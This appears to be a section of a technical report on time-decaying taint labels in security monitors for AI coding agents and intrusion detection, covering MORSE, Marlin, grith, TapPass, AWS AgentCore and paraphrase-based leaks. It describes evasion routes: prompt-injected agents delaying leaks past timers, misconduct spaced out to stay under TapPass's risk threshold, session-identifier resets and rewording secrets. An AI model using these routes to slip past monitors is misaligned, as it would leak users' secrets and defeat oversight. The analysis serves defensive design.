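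An early expiry has opposite effects on permissions and on restrictive labels:

| What expires | If it expires too early | If it expires too late |
|---|---|---|
| A permission to act | The system refuses a legitimate action | The agent keeps authority it should have lost |
| A label that restricts data | The system allows a leak | The system refuses a harmless action |

If the computer's clock jumps forward by a day, every short-lived credential stops working and the developer has to log in again. Every timed confidentiality label also disappears, and the agent may publish the password. The developer can correct a mistaken refusal by asking again, but she can't recall a public post.

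Short time limits on permissions can also defeat their purpose. Surapani and colleagues warn that when people have to authorise an agent too often, they grant broad "remember my approval" permissions.

Decay can also make a system stricter. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, gives each skill, a third-party extension for an agent, a trust score between 0 and 1. If nobody maintains the skill, its score falls from its last value $T_0$ as

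$$T(t) = T_0\, e^{-0.01t}$$

with $t$ in days since the last update. The score halves about every 69 days. A skill that starts with a perfect score leaves the highest of four trust levels after about 29 days and enters the lowest after about 139. The reasoning is that neglected software accumulates unpatched faults. If the rate is too fast, the system distrusts a good skill, which is inconvenient but safe. When an integrity label decays in the other direction, so that an untrusted web page gradually comes to count as trusted, too fast a rate gives an attacker's text authority it should never have had.

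### Four rules for removing a label

Let $s$ be the strength of a restriction, which is 1 when the agent reads the data and 0 when no restriction remains. The main options are:

| Form | Strength of the restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay with half-life $h$ | $s = 2^{-t/h}$ | The restriction halves every hour |
| Fixed expiry at time $D$ | 1 before $D$, then 0 | The label lasts until 1 May |
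| Step-count limit of $N$ | 1 for $N$ steps, then 0 | The label lasts for 20 tool calls |
| Event-triggered removal | 1 until the event, then 0 | The label lasts until the company publishes its earnings |

Exponential decay looks more gradual than it often is. If the check enforces a restriction only while its strength is at least $\theta$, the restriction ends at a definite time:

$$t = h\log_2(1/\theta)$$

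With a half-life of one hour and a threshold of 0.25, the check stops blocking after two hours, just as a two-hour timer would. The decay curve matters only if the system uses the values in between. It might start different labels at different strengths, or move from blocking a call to asking a person and then to only logging it.

Measuring a label's lifetime in steps or in hours can give very different results, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls within minutes and then wait overnight for an answer. Suppose the "team" label in the ten-step session lasts for five calls after the agent reads the file at step 1. The check still blocks the search at step 4 and the bug report at step 5, but the public calls at steps 7, 8 and 9 go through. This is close to what the developer wants, but if she had asked for the bug report last, it would have gone through too, with the port number in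 it. A hostile web page could also make the label expire early by getting the agent to make a few pointless calls.

For data such as passwords and earnings, an event is a better trigger for weakening a label than a fixed time. If a company postpones its earnings announcement by a week, a label with a fixed date expires while the figures are still secret, but a label tied to publication stays in force until they are released. The system needs a trustworthy report that the event has happened, though. If it accepts a web page's claim that the earnings are out, whoever wrote the page controls the declassification, which robust declassification forbids. For a password, a rotation record from the database itself would be safer, provided the agent can't write to that record.

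A designer can set several limits on a permission or a restrictive label. To be cautious, a permission should end when any one of its limits is reached, while a restrictive label should stay in force until all of them are. For example, a label might end only once the announcement date has passed and the company has confirmed publication.

### MORSE: decay in the investigation of break-ins

Investigators of computer break-ins have a problem much like label creep, called dependence explosion. They start from a suspicious event in the computer's logs and trace what it affected. The logs show which files a process read and wrote, but not which input led to which output. Once a web browser has read something from a malicious site, everything it writes afterwards may depend on that site. A file that records command history can spread this possible dependence further, because every new command shell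 reads it and writes to it. The resulting graph of files and processes can have millions of nodes.

MORSE, the system that Hossain and colleagues built, reduces this spread by letting some labels weaken. Each label has two numbers between 0 and 1, one for confidentiality and one for integrity, and lower numbers are more restrictive. Confidentiality is 0 for a password file and 1 for public data. Integrity is close to 0 for a file from an unknown website and 1 for highly trusted data. Data counts as confidential if its confidentiality is below 0.5, and as suspicious if its integrity is below 0.5. When a process reads a file, MORSE sets each of the process's numbers to the lower of its current value and the file's, which is the join in this scheme.

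For an ordinary process, MORSE then moves low values back towards a resting value $T$ of 0.75. At each short, regular interval it replaces the current value $v$ with $dv + (1-d)T$, where $d$ is a number between 0 and 1. This multiplies the remaining gap between $v$ and $T$ by $d$, so after $n$ intervals the value is

$$v_n = v_0 d^n + (1 - d^n)\,T$$

Values above 0.75 don't change. Hossain and colleagues chose $d$ to give a half-life of 0.25 seconds, which is the time in which the gap to the resting value halves. A process that starts at 0.15 has a gap of 0.6. After 0.25 seconds the gap is 0.3 and the value is 0.45, which still counts as suspicious. The value crosses 0.5 when the gap has shrunk to 0.25:

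$$t = 0.25 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{0.75-0.15}{0.75-0.5}\right) \approx 0.32 \text{ seconds}$$

| Time since the read | Value if it starts at 0 | Value if it starts at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1 second | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Even the most restrictive value, 0, crosses the threshold after about 0.4 seconds, so an ordinary process that read the password file half a second ago no longer counts as holding confidential data.

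Hossain and colleagues base the half-life on how long attacks take. They estimate that when a harmless process reads malicious input, the attack usually succeeds or fails within 50 to 200 milliseconds. If the process shows no sign of an attack after that, the input was probably harmless. This argument from weakening evidence applies to integrity. For confidentiality, they rely on falling retention, because programs tend to erase passwords after use. They give the integrity and confidentiality numbers the same half-life and resting value "for simplicity", so they did not derive the quarter of a second from how long programs keep secrets.

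In MORSE, only the labels of processes decay. The password file keeps its value of 0 however old it is, and a process that reads it again goes back to 0. The decay therefore does not mean that the password itself has become less sensitive.

### Copies, and processes that get no decay

MORSE also weakens a label each time an ordinary process writes data to a file. Hossain and colleagues call this attenuation. The file gets the value of the process plus 0.2, unless the file already has a lower value. Suppose a file has an integrity of 0 and three ordinary processes pass its contents on in turn, too quickly for decay to affect the values. The copies have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the third copy no longer counts as suspicious.

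The argument is fairly convincing for integrity. To carry an attack through all three copies, the original file would have to exploit a fault in the first process and make it write a second malicious file, which would have to exploit the second process, and so on. The same reasoning doesn't apply to confidentiality, because a third copy of a password file contains the same passwords as the original. MORSE's rule still gives that copy a confidentiality of 0.6, which counts as public. Hossain and colleagues justify the rule by saying that an attacker can't control whether an ordinary process writes out the confidential data it has read. This makes deliberate theft less likely, but it doesn't make the copy less sensitive.

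MORSE applies neither kind of weakening to a process that may be running an attacker's code, because such a process could evade the restrictions by waiting half a second before sending a secret, or by copying it three times first. MORSE treats a process as suspicious if it loads or runs low-integrity code, or if another suspicious process injects code into it. The label of a suspicious process never recovers, and everything the process writes gets the full restriction.

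Harmless programs that a suspicious process has started belong to an intermediate class, because the attacker chose their settings. Their labels recover half as fast, gain only 0.1 with each copy, and have a resting value of 0.45. Because this value is below 0.5, a process in this class that has read suspicious data stays suspicious however long it waits.

### Tests on the DARPA attacks

Hossain and colleagues tested MORSE on logs from two exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which an independent team attacked Linux and FreeBSD computers while ordinary activity continued. The logs contain about 809 million events and 13 instances of attacks. In one of them, the attacker logs in with stolen credentials and runs ransomware disguised as CCleaner, a common clean-up program. Soon afterwards, the user's routine backup copies all his files to another server, including those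 the ransomware has encrypted. A simple trace of the attack therefore includes a lot of harmless backup activity.

Hossain and colleagues compared MORSE with the alarm rules of their earlier system, SLEUTH, without decay or attenuation. Adding decay and attenuation cut the number of alarms by a factor of 11.4 on average, and they report that MORSE missed no attacks at the chosen settings. The graphs that summarise each attack became 35 times smaller on average and lost no relevant nodes. The ransomware graph, for example, shrank from about 3,100 nodes to 39.

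The improvement varied a lot between graphs. One didn't shrink at all, and another still had about 2,000 nodes because the attacker had planted a malicious login server that stayed in use throughout the exercise. Many false alarms also remained. Without decay and attenuation, the two exercises produced 1.69 million and 0.59 million alarms, so a tenfold cut leaves roughly 169,000 and 59,000, compared with 126 and 425 true positives. MORSE then groups related alarms and ranks the groups.

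Hossain and colleagues varied the attenuation and the half-life to see how much weakening was safe, and plotted the missed attacks (false negatives). False negatives were generally absent with an attenuation of 0.2 or less. They rose above 0.25 because some services pass downloaded data through an intermediate channel before saving it, and two increases of 0.25 are enough to reach the threshold. False negatives didn't rise significantly until the half-life was at least four times shorter than the chosen value, at about 0.06 seconds. The chosen half-life therefore has some margin, though these curves come from the same attacks as the main results.

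Alarms about leaks of confidential data fell the most, by a factor of 23 on average, but this is limited evidence about confidentiality labels. The alarm is raised only when a process has read confidential data and been exposed to suspicious input, and then writes to a network connection not cleared for confidential data. In the running example, it would cover only data labelled "team, untrusted". A trusted program that accidentally published a password would raise no alarm even without decay. The test also treated only two account files and the system logs as confidential. Its list of missed events contains only deliberate attacks, so it doesn't estimate how many accidental leaks the decay of confidentiality labels would let through.

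### Evasion by waiting or copying

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit decay by waiting between reading and writing, and could exploit attenuation by making many intermediate copies. Their defence depends on recognising the attacker's processes, which get no decay, so the attacker's easiest course is to use a process that MORSE classifies as ordinary.

Such a process normally changes classification when it runs malicious code. But programs such as Python and the command shell can read a script as if it were data, so MORSE treats anything they read as code. MORSE also raises an alarm when a process with suspicious data prepares part of its memory to run as code.

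Stolen credentials are harder to deal with because the attacker's command shell looks like the user's. MORSE treats the shell as ordinary until the shell does something suspicious, such as running a downloaded program. When enough alarms trace back to the shell, MORSE reclassifies it as suspicious and applies the stricter rules to the shell's earlier actions as well.

An attacker could also rely on copying that the system already does, such as a nightly backup. Starting a new copying program wouldn't help, since MORSE would put that program in the intermediate class. The attacker would need several existing routines that happen to copy his data one after another, and Hossain and colleagues consider these hard to find.

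An analyst who suspects that decay has hidden part of an attack can rerun the analysis with slower decay or none. The logs still contain every event, and producing a graph takes less than a tenth of a second on average. MORSE can use a generous decay rule partly because it only raises alarms and a later run can correct its mistakes. When a check decides whether to publish a text, a later run cannot undo a mistaken publication.

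### Different rates, and Marlin's limits

In *Incorporating Gradients to Rules*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) criticise MORSE for using the same decay rates for every ordinary process. A browser that starts Python is unusual and may be running a malicious script, so suspicion should fade slowly in that case, but it can fade quickly after a routine event. They also warn that an attacker could start many irrelevant processes, or connect to harmless destinations, until the suspicion has faded. Their system, CAPTAIN, learns separate rates from logs of normal activity. It produced over 90% fewer false alarms on average than traditional rule-based systems, but it needs training logs that are free of attacks.

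In *MARLIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), labels expire instead of weakening gradually. Marlin compares a computer's activity with diagrams of known attacks, and each label records how much of a diagram has matched. Marlin drops a label that goes too long or passes through too many steps without a new match. Each new match resets both the elapsed time and the step count.

Li and colleagues chose six steps and suggest a lifetime of two to eight hours. Shorter lifetimes risk missing slow attacks, and longer ones fill the computer's memory with labels. Even two hours is more than 20,000 times the 0.32 seconds in the MORSE example, although both systems were tested partly on logs from the same DARPA exercise. MORSE's half-life reflects how quickly malicious input takes over a program, while Marlin's lifetime has to cover the hours an attacker may wait between steps of an attack.

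Li and colleagues inserted harmless actions into three attacks to hide the connection between suspicious ones. Marlin detected all three attacks, while two other systems stopped connecting the suspicious actions after an average of four or five harmless ones. Four or five actions is within Marlin's limit of six steps, so an attacker who knew the limit could presumably evade Marlin by inserting a few more.

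## Decaying labels in agent tools, and the case for and against them

MORSE lets labels decay on ordinary programs because such programs tend to erase a password after using it. An agent's context keeps the password, so label decay there needs a different justification. Several companies have nevertheless put timers into products that supervise agents, and one such product, grith, used a half-life of about a minute.

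grith supervises coding agents from outside. As grith explains in a post announcing the tool, it intercepts the agent's file accesses, network connections and new processes at the level of the operating system and gives each one a risk score. No language model takes part in the decision.

### The half-life in grith's May 2026 version

grith runs each call through several filters and adds up their scores. Under its *Scoring rules* of May 2026, grith allowed calls with a total below 3.0, refused those with 8.0 or more, and held the rest for a person to review.

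One filter dealt with taint. When the agent read a sensitive file, the filter recorded the time and the kind of file, then added to the score of later network calls, shell commands and file writes in the same session. The addition started at 5.0 for an SSH private key (used to log in to other computers), 4.5 for cloud credentials and 3.0 for an environment file, a file of application settings that often includes passwords. According to grith's *14. Taint tracking*, it had a half-life of about 60 seconds. For a starting weight $w$ and a time $t$ in seconds, the addition was therefore

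$$w \times 2^{-t/60}$$

Suppose the configuration file in the running example is an environment file, and the post to the public tracker gets the full weight because it is a network call.

| Time since the read | Environment file | SSH private key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 30 seconds (the agent fetches the web page) | 2.12 | 3.54 |
| 1 minute | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 minutes | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 minutes (the agent posts to the tracker) | 0.09 | 0.16 |

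By minute 5, five half-lives have passed and the 3.0 has shrunk to 3.0/32, or about 0.09. This can change the verdict only if the other filters have already brought the total within 0.1 of a threshold. The filter was weak even in the first minute, since reading an environment file could by itself hold up a call only at the moment of the read, and reading an SSH key could do so for about 44 seconds. The password is still in the context, and the model can copy it into the post as easily at minute 5 as at minute 0.

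grith also gave a discount to familiar kinds of call. If it had recorded a kind of call at least eight times and rated it as highly trusted, it could subtract up to 4 points from the total. At a trust rating of 0.95, the discount took off 90%, so a total of 3.0 became 0.3. An agent that posted to the same tracker every day might therefore have faced no check even seconds after reading the password.

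The May page also says that the addition "resets" when the program closes the sensitive file, but doesn't specify whether this clears the score or restarts the clock. Clearing the score would defeat the purpose, because a tool that reads a file usually closes it within milliseconds, before the text reaches the model.

The page's tuning advice contradicts the formula. For legitimate work that outlasts the half-life, grith suggested raising the half-life to, say, 300 seconds, and warned that this would weaken detection. But with that setting, the environment file would still add 1.5 at minute 5, sixteen times as much as before. A longer half-life therefore makes slow legitimate tasks more likely to need approval and slow leaks easier to detect. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions would have to shorten the half-life, which would weaken detection.

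### What replaced it in August

By August 2026, grith's documentation no longer mentioned a half-life for taint. grith's *15. Taint tracking* and grith's *Session containment* describe four mechanisms with different lifetimes:

| Mechanism | What starts it | How long it lasts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint entry | Access to a sensitive file | One hour | Adds 3.0 to 5.0 to most later network calls |
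| Proximity bonus | A sensitive read, if no other taint rule applies | 30 seconds | Adds 1.5 to a network call |
| Containment window | A sensitive read, or any call that carries taint | Ten minutes, restarted by each new trigger | Adds 2.0 to 4.5 to calls that could send data out |
| Session lock | Access to SSH keys and a few similar files | Until the session ends | Suspends lists of trusted destinations and earlier approvals |

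An old read still counts for less than a recent one, but its weight now falls in steps instead of along a curve.

grith's *Containment walkthrough* describes an agent that sends data to an unfamiliar website after reading an environment file. The call normally scores 4.5 and needs a person's approval, but during the ten-minute window it scores 9.0 and grith refuses it. In the running example, the post at minute 5 would therefore fail if the tracker is an unfamiliar site, whereas in May the file would have added 0.09 to the post's score. A request to download from a trusted package registry scores exactly 3.0 during the window, which grith still allows.

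It is less clear what happens to the post between ten minutes and an hour. According to the filter's own page, the filter adds 4.0 to such a request for as long as the taint entry lasts. The total would then be 8.5, and the post would be refused again. But grith's more general page, *Taint tracking*, says that taint now has to be connected to the call, not just present in the session. In that case, the score would drop back to 4.5 and a person would decide.

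Previously, any taint in the session added 3.0 to the score for every process the agent started afterwards. Now a new process adds to the score only if its command shows some sign of a data flow, such as naming the sensitive file or a variable derived from it. A compiler that starts a thousand times during a build no longer adds to the score. However, the check looks at file names and not at contents, so it doesn't connect a command to the file if the model typed the password directly into the command. Other filters in grith scan commands for text that looks like a secret.

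The session lock has no timer, and grith explains why in its documentation: "An attacker cannot wait it out." The lock makes every call go through full scoring, including calls to destinations the developer approved earlier, but it doesn't block anything by itself. Reading environment files does not trigger it, because agents routinely read their own credential files when they start, and grith did not want this to put every session in its strictest mode. The lock clears only when the session ends, so a script that automatically restarts a failed run also clears it by starting a new session.

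grith has explained some of these choices. grith's *16. Session containment* says that raising the score of compilers during the window "flooded operators with prompts", and grith's *Changelog* (2026) lists other false alarms that the August release fixed. Neither gives a reason for dropping the half-life, so its removal is not evidence that decay had failed.

### The two clocks in TapPass

In TapPass, a product that runs a series of checks on every agent request, taint labels expire after 30 minutes, according to TapPass' *Session Governance*. The product also has a half-life, but it doesn't apply to labels. Before a label expires, TapPass can stop an agent from putting an address it fetched from an outside site into a shell command two requests later.

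TapPass applies the 30-minute half-life to a separate risk score and blocks the session when that score reaches 80. The score adds up signs of misconduct by the agent, such as deception, blackmail, phishing and unauthorised sharing. The half-life therefore determines how long an agent's past behaviour counts against it, not how long a password stays secret.

Misconduct that is spread out can stay under such a limit indefinitely. Suppose each incident adds 40 points. Two incidents in quick succession bring the score to 80 and end the session. If the incidents are 30 minutes apart, the score just after each one is 40, 60, 70, 75 and so on, and never reaches 80. TapPass adds bonus points when a session includes several kinds of misconduct, so the agent in this example would have to keep to one kind to stay under the limit.

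### Event windows in AWS AgentCore

Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on what an agent has already done in a session. The rules match recorded events, such as a particular tool returning a particular result, and put no labels on data. Every condition has a time window of at most 24 hours.

Some rules remove a permission when the window closes. In one example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may look up an account balance only if a transfer has completed in the last five minutes. Other rules lift a restriction, as in another AWS example that forbids an agent from making a second transfer within a minute of the first. A developer could use this second kind of rule to forbid public posts for an hour after the agent reads the configuration file. The rule would act like a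 confidentiality label with a fixed expiry, with the same risk if the hour is too short.

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* also gives an example that works more like a permanent label. An agent that has opened a patient's record may not call any external service for the rest of the session. This stops a manipulated agent from sending the record out, but it also blocks notifications that have nothing to do with the patient. Label creep causes the same problem, although this rule doesn't use labels.

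The example may not hold for very long sessions. A session ends only after 24 hours of inactivity, but a condition can cover at most the last 24 hours. If an agent stays active for longer than that, the read would apparently fall outside that period and external calls would become possible again.

A new session also starts with an empty history, and the calling application chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit on the number of calls by changing the identifier. The rule about patient records would have the same weakness if an application changed the identifier but kept the old conversation in the model's context.

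### The argument for decay

None of these products comes with a full argument for letting an agent's labels weaken. The version below is a reconstruction from remarks by their makers and from the reasoning behind MORSE:

- Most calls that an agent makes long after a sensitive read have nothing to do with that read.
- Stopping a harmless call has a real cost.
- When an agent does leak something, it usually does so soon after reading it.

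If all of this is true, a monitor that gives less weight to older reads will avoid many false alarms and miss few leaks.

The claim about late calls has some support. grith makes this claim about an agent that runs `git push` (which uploads code) an hour after reading an environment file. In the ten-step session, four of the five calls that the check refused used nothing from the configuration file. *Sightline* (2026) provides broader evidence with a method that estimates which inputs flow into a tool call and drops the labels of the others. On an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the method removed half of the labels that calls had inherited from inputs that didn't flow into them, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes.

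Agents therefore carry many labels they don't need. But decay requires old labels to be less necessary than new ones, and the result doesn't show this because Sightline selects labels by estimated influence, not age. Age could easily be a poor guide in ordinary work. A bug report or a final summary comes at the end of a task and draws on what the agent read at the beginning, while the files it opened just before writing may be irrelevant.

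Even if most late calls are unrelated to the read, a timer affects all of them. If an agent makes 100 late calls and only two use the secret, a timer that releases the other 98 releases those two as well.

### The cost of false alarms

This is the best-supported part of the argument. Anthropic reports on its engineering blog that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that approval fatigue set in as the prompts multiplied. In its announcement, grith says that most people eventually switch to automatic approval because nobody can work while reviewing forty prompts an hour. The 93% figure does not show how many approvals were mistakes, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Even so, forty prompts an hour would give people a strong reason to turn the check off.

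Restrictive labels also reduce what agents can do. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to test whether a better arrangement of agents and tools could avoid this. Some features of the network correlated strongly with the loss of usefulness (up to 0.96), but no design choice could fully prevent the loss as long as labels could only become stricter. The paper concludes that such systems need declassification.

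Labels therefore have to be relaxed somehow, but these findings don't favour timers over other methods. Narrower labels, child branches and exact releases also reduce the number of prompts, and they take into account what a call contains or what the agent has read.

How much a false alarm should count depends on what it prevents. Let $c$ be the cost of interrupting the developer once, $H$ the harm of a leak, and $p(t)$ the probability that a call at time $t$ would leak the secret. Assuming that the developer would recognise a leak, the interruption is worthwhile if

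$$p(t) > \frac{c}{H}$$

Suppose a leaked password does 10,000 times as much harm as an interruption. A check should then interrupt any call with a leak probability above 1 in 10,000. If the probability is 2% just after the agent reads the password and halves every minute, the check can let calls through after about 7.6 minutes. But if the probability falls only to 0.1% and stays there because the password is still in the context, interruptions remain worthwhile for the whole session.

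These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real curve. The disagreement is over whether the risk from an old read eventually becomes negligible. Using a half-life that runs down to zero means assuming that it does, but while the model can still read the text, the risk more likely levels off above zero.

### Whether leaks follow reads quickly

MORSE's short half-life relied on attacks on ordinary programs succeeding or failing almost at once. An attack on an agent has no such deadline, because the secret remains available until the agent's software removes it from the context. Cloudflare, which runs agents that search code for security flaws, says their context fills up about an hour into the work. An hour was 60 half-lives under grith's May rule.

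The rule would also have stopped being effective before the end of shorter sessions. A sample session summary on grith's website shows an agent that performed 23 actions in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Reading an environment file at the start would have added only 0.14 to the score of a network call at the end. The session is only an illustration, but it is not unusual.

Some leaks do happen quickly. In the GitHub attacks described earlier, the agent fetches the private data and then publishes it with little other work in between. A 30-second bonus or a ten-minute window would probably catch many such attacks, as long as the attacker had no reason to delay.

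Attackers who know about a timer have a reason to delay a leak. Under the May rule, even an SSH key could not hold up a call by itself after 44 seconds, and a coding agent can spend that long running tests. An injected instruction would only need to place the leak at the end of the task, when the agent was going to post something anyway. Accidental leaks may also come late, because agents often write their reports last. Both points are inferences from how agents work. There don't appear to be any published measurements of how long after reading sensitive data an agent leaks it.

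Researchers who study persistent attacks on agents do not assume that danger fades over time. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which covers attacks that spread between agents, treats an agent's state as contaminated at time $t$ if the agent read anything untrusted at any time $t_r \leq t$, however long ago. Only a procedure outside the model can clear the contamination, so the model cannot clear its own output.

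### The missing evaluation

As of late 2026, no controlled evaluation of decaying labels in language-model agents appears to have been published. grith's documentation gives default settings but doesn't report how many leaks or false alarms different half-lives produce, and TapPass's documentation gives no such figures for its 30 minutes. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes a filter that rejects entries in an agent's memory whose taint is too high. It mentions timestamp-based checks as a possible extension but does not test them.

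The nearest controlled test concerns web applications. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) describes a detector for cases where a website lets users open records that belong to someone else. The detector collects evidence that a user is entitled to a record, and the weight of this evidence decays exponentially. In a simulation, the researchers varied the rate and kept everything else the same:

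| Decay coefficient, per unit of simulated time | Half-life, in the same units | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no decay | 60.43% |
| 0.000001 | about 693,000 | 60.43% |
| 0.00001 | about 69,300 | 56.63% |

The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and higher is better. All evidence expired after 150,000 units. At the slower decay rate, it lost at most about 14% of its weight before then, so the result did not change. At the faster rate, the detector did worse, and its false-positive rate rose to 33.65%.

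This has little bearing on labels, because the decaying quantity was evidence in favour of access. When it faded too early, the detector apparently raised alarms about legitimate users, whereas a restrictive label that fades too early allows leaks. The one conclusion that probably applies to labels is the paper's advice to base the decay rate on how long the evidence stays valid, instead of optimising it separately.

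A useful test of decaying labels in agents would need tasks that last for hours, with leaks at different delays after the agent reads sensitive data. Some leaks would be accidental, and others would be planned by an attacker who knows the timer. The test would also have to compare decay with other methods at the same number of interruptions, since any rule that relaxes labels will reduce interruptions.

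### Using decay only to rank alerts

A defender of decay can accept most of these objections and give decay a smaller role. The label stays fixed, and the time since the read only affects which calls a reviewer looks at first. If recent reads are more suspicious, a reviewer who gets through only part of the list will see the more suspicious calls. A wrong half-life only puts the list in a worse order.

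This works well for reviewing logs after the fact, which is how MORSE uses decay. It works for live calls only if they wait for review. If an unreviewed call goes ahead anyway, a low rank has the same effect as permission. grith's scores had this effect in May, because a call with a low enough total ran without review.

Even ranking by age can be misleading. In the ten-step session, it would put the search at step 4 first and the bug report at step 5 second, although only the report uses anything from the configuration file. If the developer had asked for the report last, it would have been last on the list. An estimate of influence such as Sightline's would probably give a better order.

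### No decay after untrusted input

Another reply is to let labels weaken only until the agent reads something an attacker could have written. MORSE has a similar rule for processes that may be running an attacker's code. In an agent, any untrusted text in the context can have the same effect as such code, so labels would have to stop weakening as soon as the text arrives.

In the running example, the agent reads the web page half a minute after the configuration file. By then, the file's score would have fallen from 3.0 to 2.12 under grith's May formula. Restoring the score to 3.0 would be safer than freezing it at 2.12, because the decay was based on the assumption that nobody was manipulating the agent. That assumption no longer holds once the page is in the context, and the password can still be stolen.

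grith's session lock makes a different distinction. It depends on which file the agent has read and not on whether the agent has met untrusted text. A session with an SSH key therefore stays locked even if it contains only trusted data, while a session with an environment file and a hostile web page relies on timers.

The web page's integrity label should not decay, because nobody learns anything new about the page by waiting. In Bhardwaj's scheme for software extensions, trust never rises with time alone, and an extension regains trust only when someone updates it and the system evaluates it again.

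This reply deals with attackers who wait, but labels would then rarely decay, because coding agents read documentation, issue reports and other people's code in most sessions, often within the first few minutes. In the remaining sessions, decay could still allow an accidental leak.

### Events instead of timers

A system can also relax a label when an event reduces the risk. Surapani and colleagues list changes that can make an agent's permissions out of date, such as the end of the task, new instructions from the user or a change in how sensitive a file is. They recommend checkpoints at which the system reviews the agent's authority. Applying this idea to labels extends their proposal, and not every event on the list is suitable. The end of a task is a good reason to withdraw a permission but not to drop a label, because a password the agent read during the task is still in its context.

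For a password, the obvious event for removing the label is rotation, but the system has to determine which version the agent read. If the agent opened the configuration file after the rotation, its context contains the new password, and the label must stay. A monitor that records only file names and times, as grith does, would have to compare the read time with the rotation time.

A fresh context is the event that fits agents best. If the program starts a new conversation and carries nothing over from the old one, the model can no longer reveal the password from memory, and the context can go back to its original label. *MemLineage* (2026) describes FIDES as working this way, erasing its labels at the end of each run. Anything the agent has saved elsewhere still needs its own label.

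In the ten-step session, the program could start a new context after the bug report at step 5. The agent would then correct the spelling mistake, publish the readme, look up the licence and answer the stranger without asking anyone. The developer would get two requests, for the search and the report, instead of five. A timer that ran out after step 5 would have produced the same two requests, but only because the bug report came early. With a fresh context, the order doesn't matter, because if the developer asked for the report at the end, the agent would have to reopen the configuration file to find the port number, and the label would return.

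## Paraphrase, summary and other transformations

Label creep arises because a system labels text by its origin. A system can avoid it by examining the outgoing text instead, an approach called content matching here. When the coding agent posts to the public tracker, the system searches the post for anything it recognises from the configuration file. The agent can then answer a stranger's question about a licence without approval, because nothing in the answer resembles the file. However, the system has to recognise the file's content even after a language model has reworded it, which these models do often.

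### One sentence in five forms

Suppose the configuration file contains the comment "The production database accepts 40 connections on port 5433", and the team wants to keep both numbers private. The table shows five ways in which the sentence could end up in a public post, followed by a harmless bug report. It gives the results one would expect from three methods:

- Exact matching searches the post for the source's own wording.
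- Embedding similarity uses a model that turns a whole passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The check reports a match if the two lists are close enough.
- A context label covers everything the model writes after it has read the file.

| Form | Text of the post | Exact matching | Embedding similarity | Context label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "The production database accepts 40 connections on port 5433." | match | match | team |
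| Paraphrase | "Our live data store listens on 5433 and takes up to forty clients." | no match | probably a match | team |
| Translation | The same sentence in German | no match | a match only if the model handles both languages | team |
| Aggregation | "Our three databases accept 60 connections on average." | no match | probably a match | team |
| Encoding | The sentence in Base64, which writes any data as letters and digits | no match | no match | team |
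| Harmless report | "The application times out when it opens a database connection." | no match | possibly a match | team |

Exact matching finds only the quotation. A filter for the number 5433 would also find the paraphrase and the translation, but someone would have to know in advance that this number matters. Embedding similarity handles rewording better, but it partly measures whether two texts share a topic, so it may give the harmless report a high score. The context label remains attached through all five transformations. It also restricts the harmless report to the team, so the check would block that report from being posted.

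### Substring matching in ZeptoClaw

ZeptoClaw, a small personal AI assistant, uses exact matching. According to the source code of version 0.9.1, it labels the results of its web tools and most plug-ins as network data and stores the first 200 bytes of each result (about 200 characters of English). It blocks shell commands that contain an entire stored snippet. This stops the agent from downloading a one-line command and running it unchanged.

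Most web pages are longer than 200 bytes. If a harmful command appears in the middle of a page, the agent can copy it word for word without ZeptoClaw detecting it, because the command doesn't include the start of the page. An exact copy of the snippet can also go undetected, because ZeptoClaw compares the snippet with the tool call in JSON, a data format that writes line breaks and quotation marks as two-character codes. A snippet that contains either will not match its own copy.

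Very short results cause the opposite error. If a plug-in returns "ok", ZeptoClaw stores that string and then blocks any shell command that contains it, including one with the word "token". According to a comment in the code, the program skips empty results because they would match every call.

ZeptoClaw handles secrets separately. It searches every tool result for nine known prefixes, such as those of OpenAI and Amazon keys, and stores each prefix with up to 20 of the characters that follow. It looks for these strings in shell commands, web requests and outgoing messages. This should work well for keys with a fixed format, as long as the agent copies them unchanged. But the database password in the running example has no such prefix, so ZeptoClaw wouldn't store it. ZeptoClaw also doesn't label ordinary file reads, so the agent could post the password verbatim.

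The method takes little compute and no extra model calls, and long results rarely cause false alarms. It is a reasonable guard against accidental copying of well-known kinds of key, but it offers little protection against a model that rewrites what it reads.

### Semantic laundering

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, use the term semantic laundering for the loss of restrictions when a model rewords a text. Let $\mathcal{T}(t)$ be the set of restrictions on a text $t$, and let $\phi$ be a transformation by a language model, such as a summary or a translation. Laundering occurs when

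$$\mathcal{T}(\phi(t)) \subset \mathcal{T}(t)$$

so that the new text has lost at least one restriction, although it keeps the meaning. In their example, a company has a secret project with the codename Titan, and a bug report passes through two rewordings:

1. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication"
2. "Resolved authentication issue in flagship project"
3. "Improved login security"

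A filter for the word "Titan" finds only the first version.

The definition also needs the requirement that the meaning survives, although the formula doesn't include it. Without it, a summary that leaves out the secret would count as laundering. The Titan example is borderline. "Improved login security" gives nothing away if the company only wants to hide the codename, but it may still be a leak if the company also wants to hide that the project's login code had a serious fault.

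Wu and Gong's Distributed Sentinel restricts a text according to its source rather than its wording. Each message between agents carries a signed token that points to the records it came from. When an agent tries to send something outside the company, the system requests permission from the department that owns each record, and the department's software returns only yes or no. Wu and Gong prove that a token never carries too few restrictions, though it may carry too many, because rewording a text doesn't change where it came from. The system applies the join rule of basic tracking to messages between agents.

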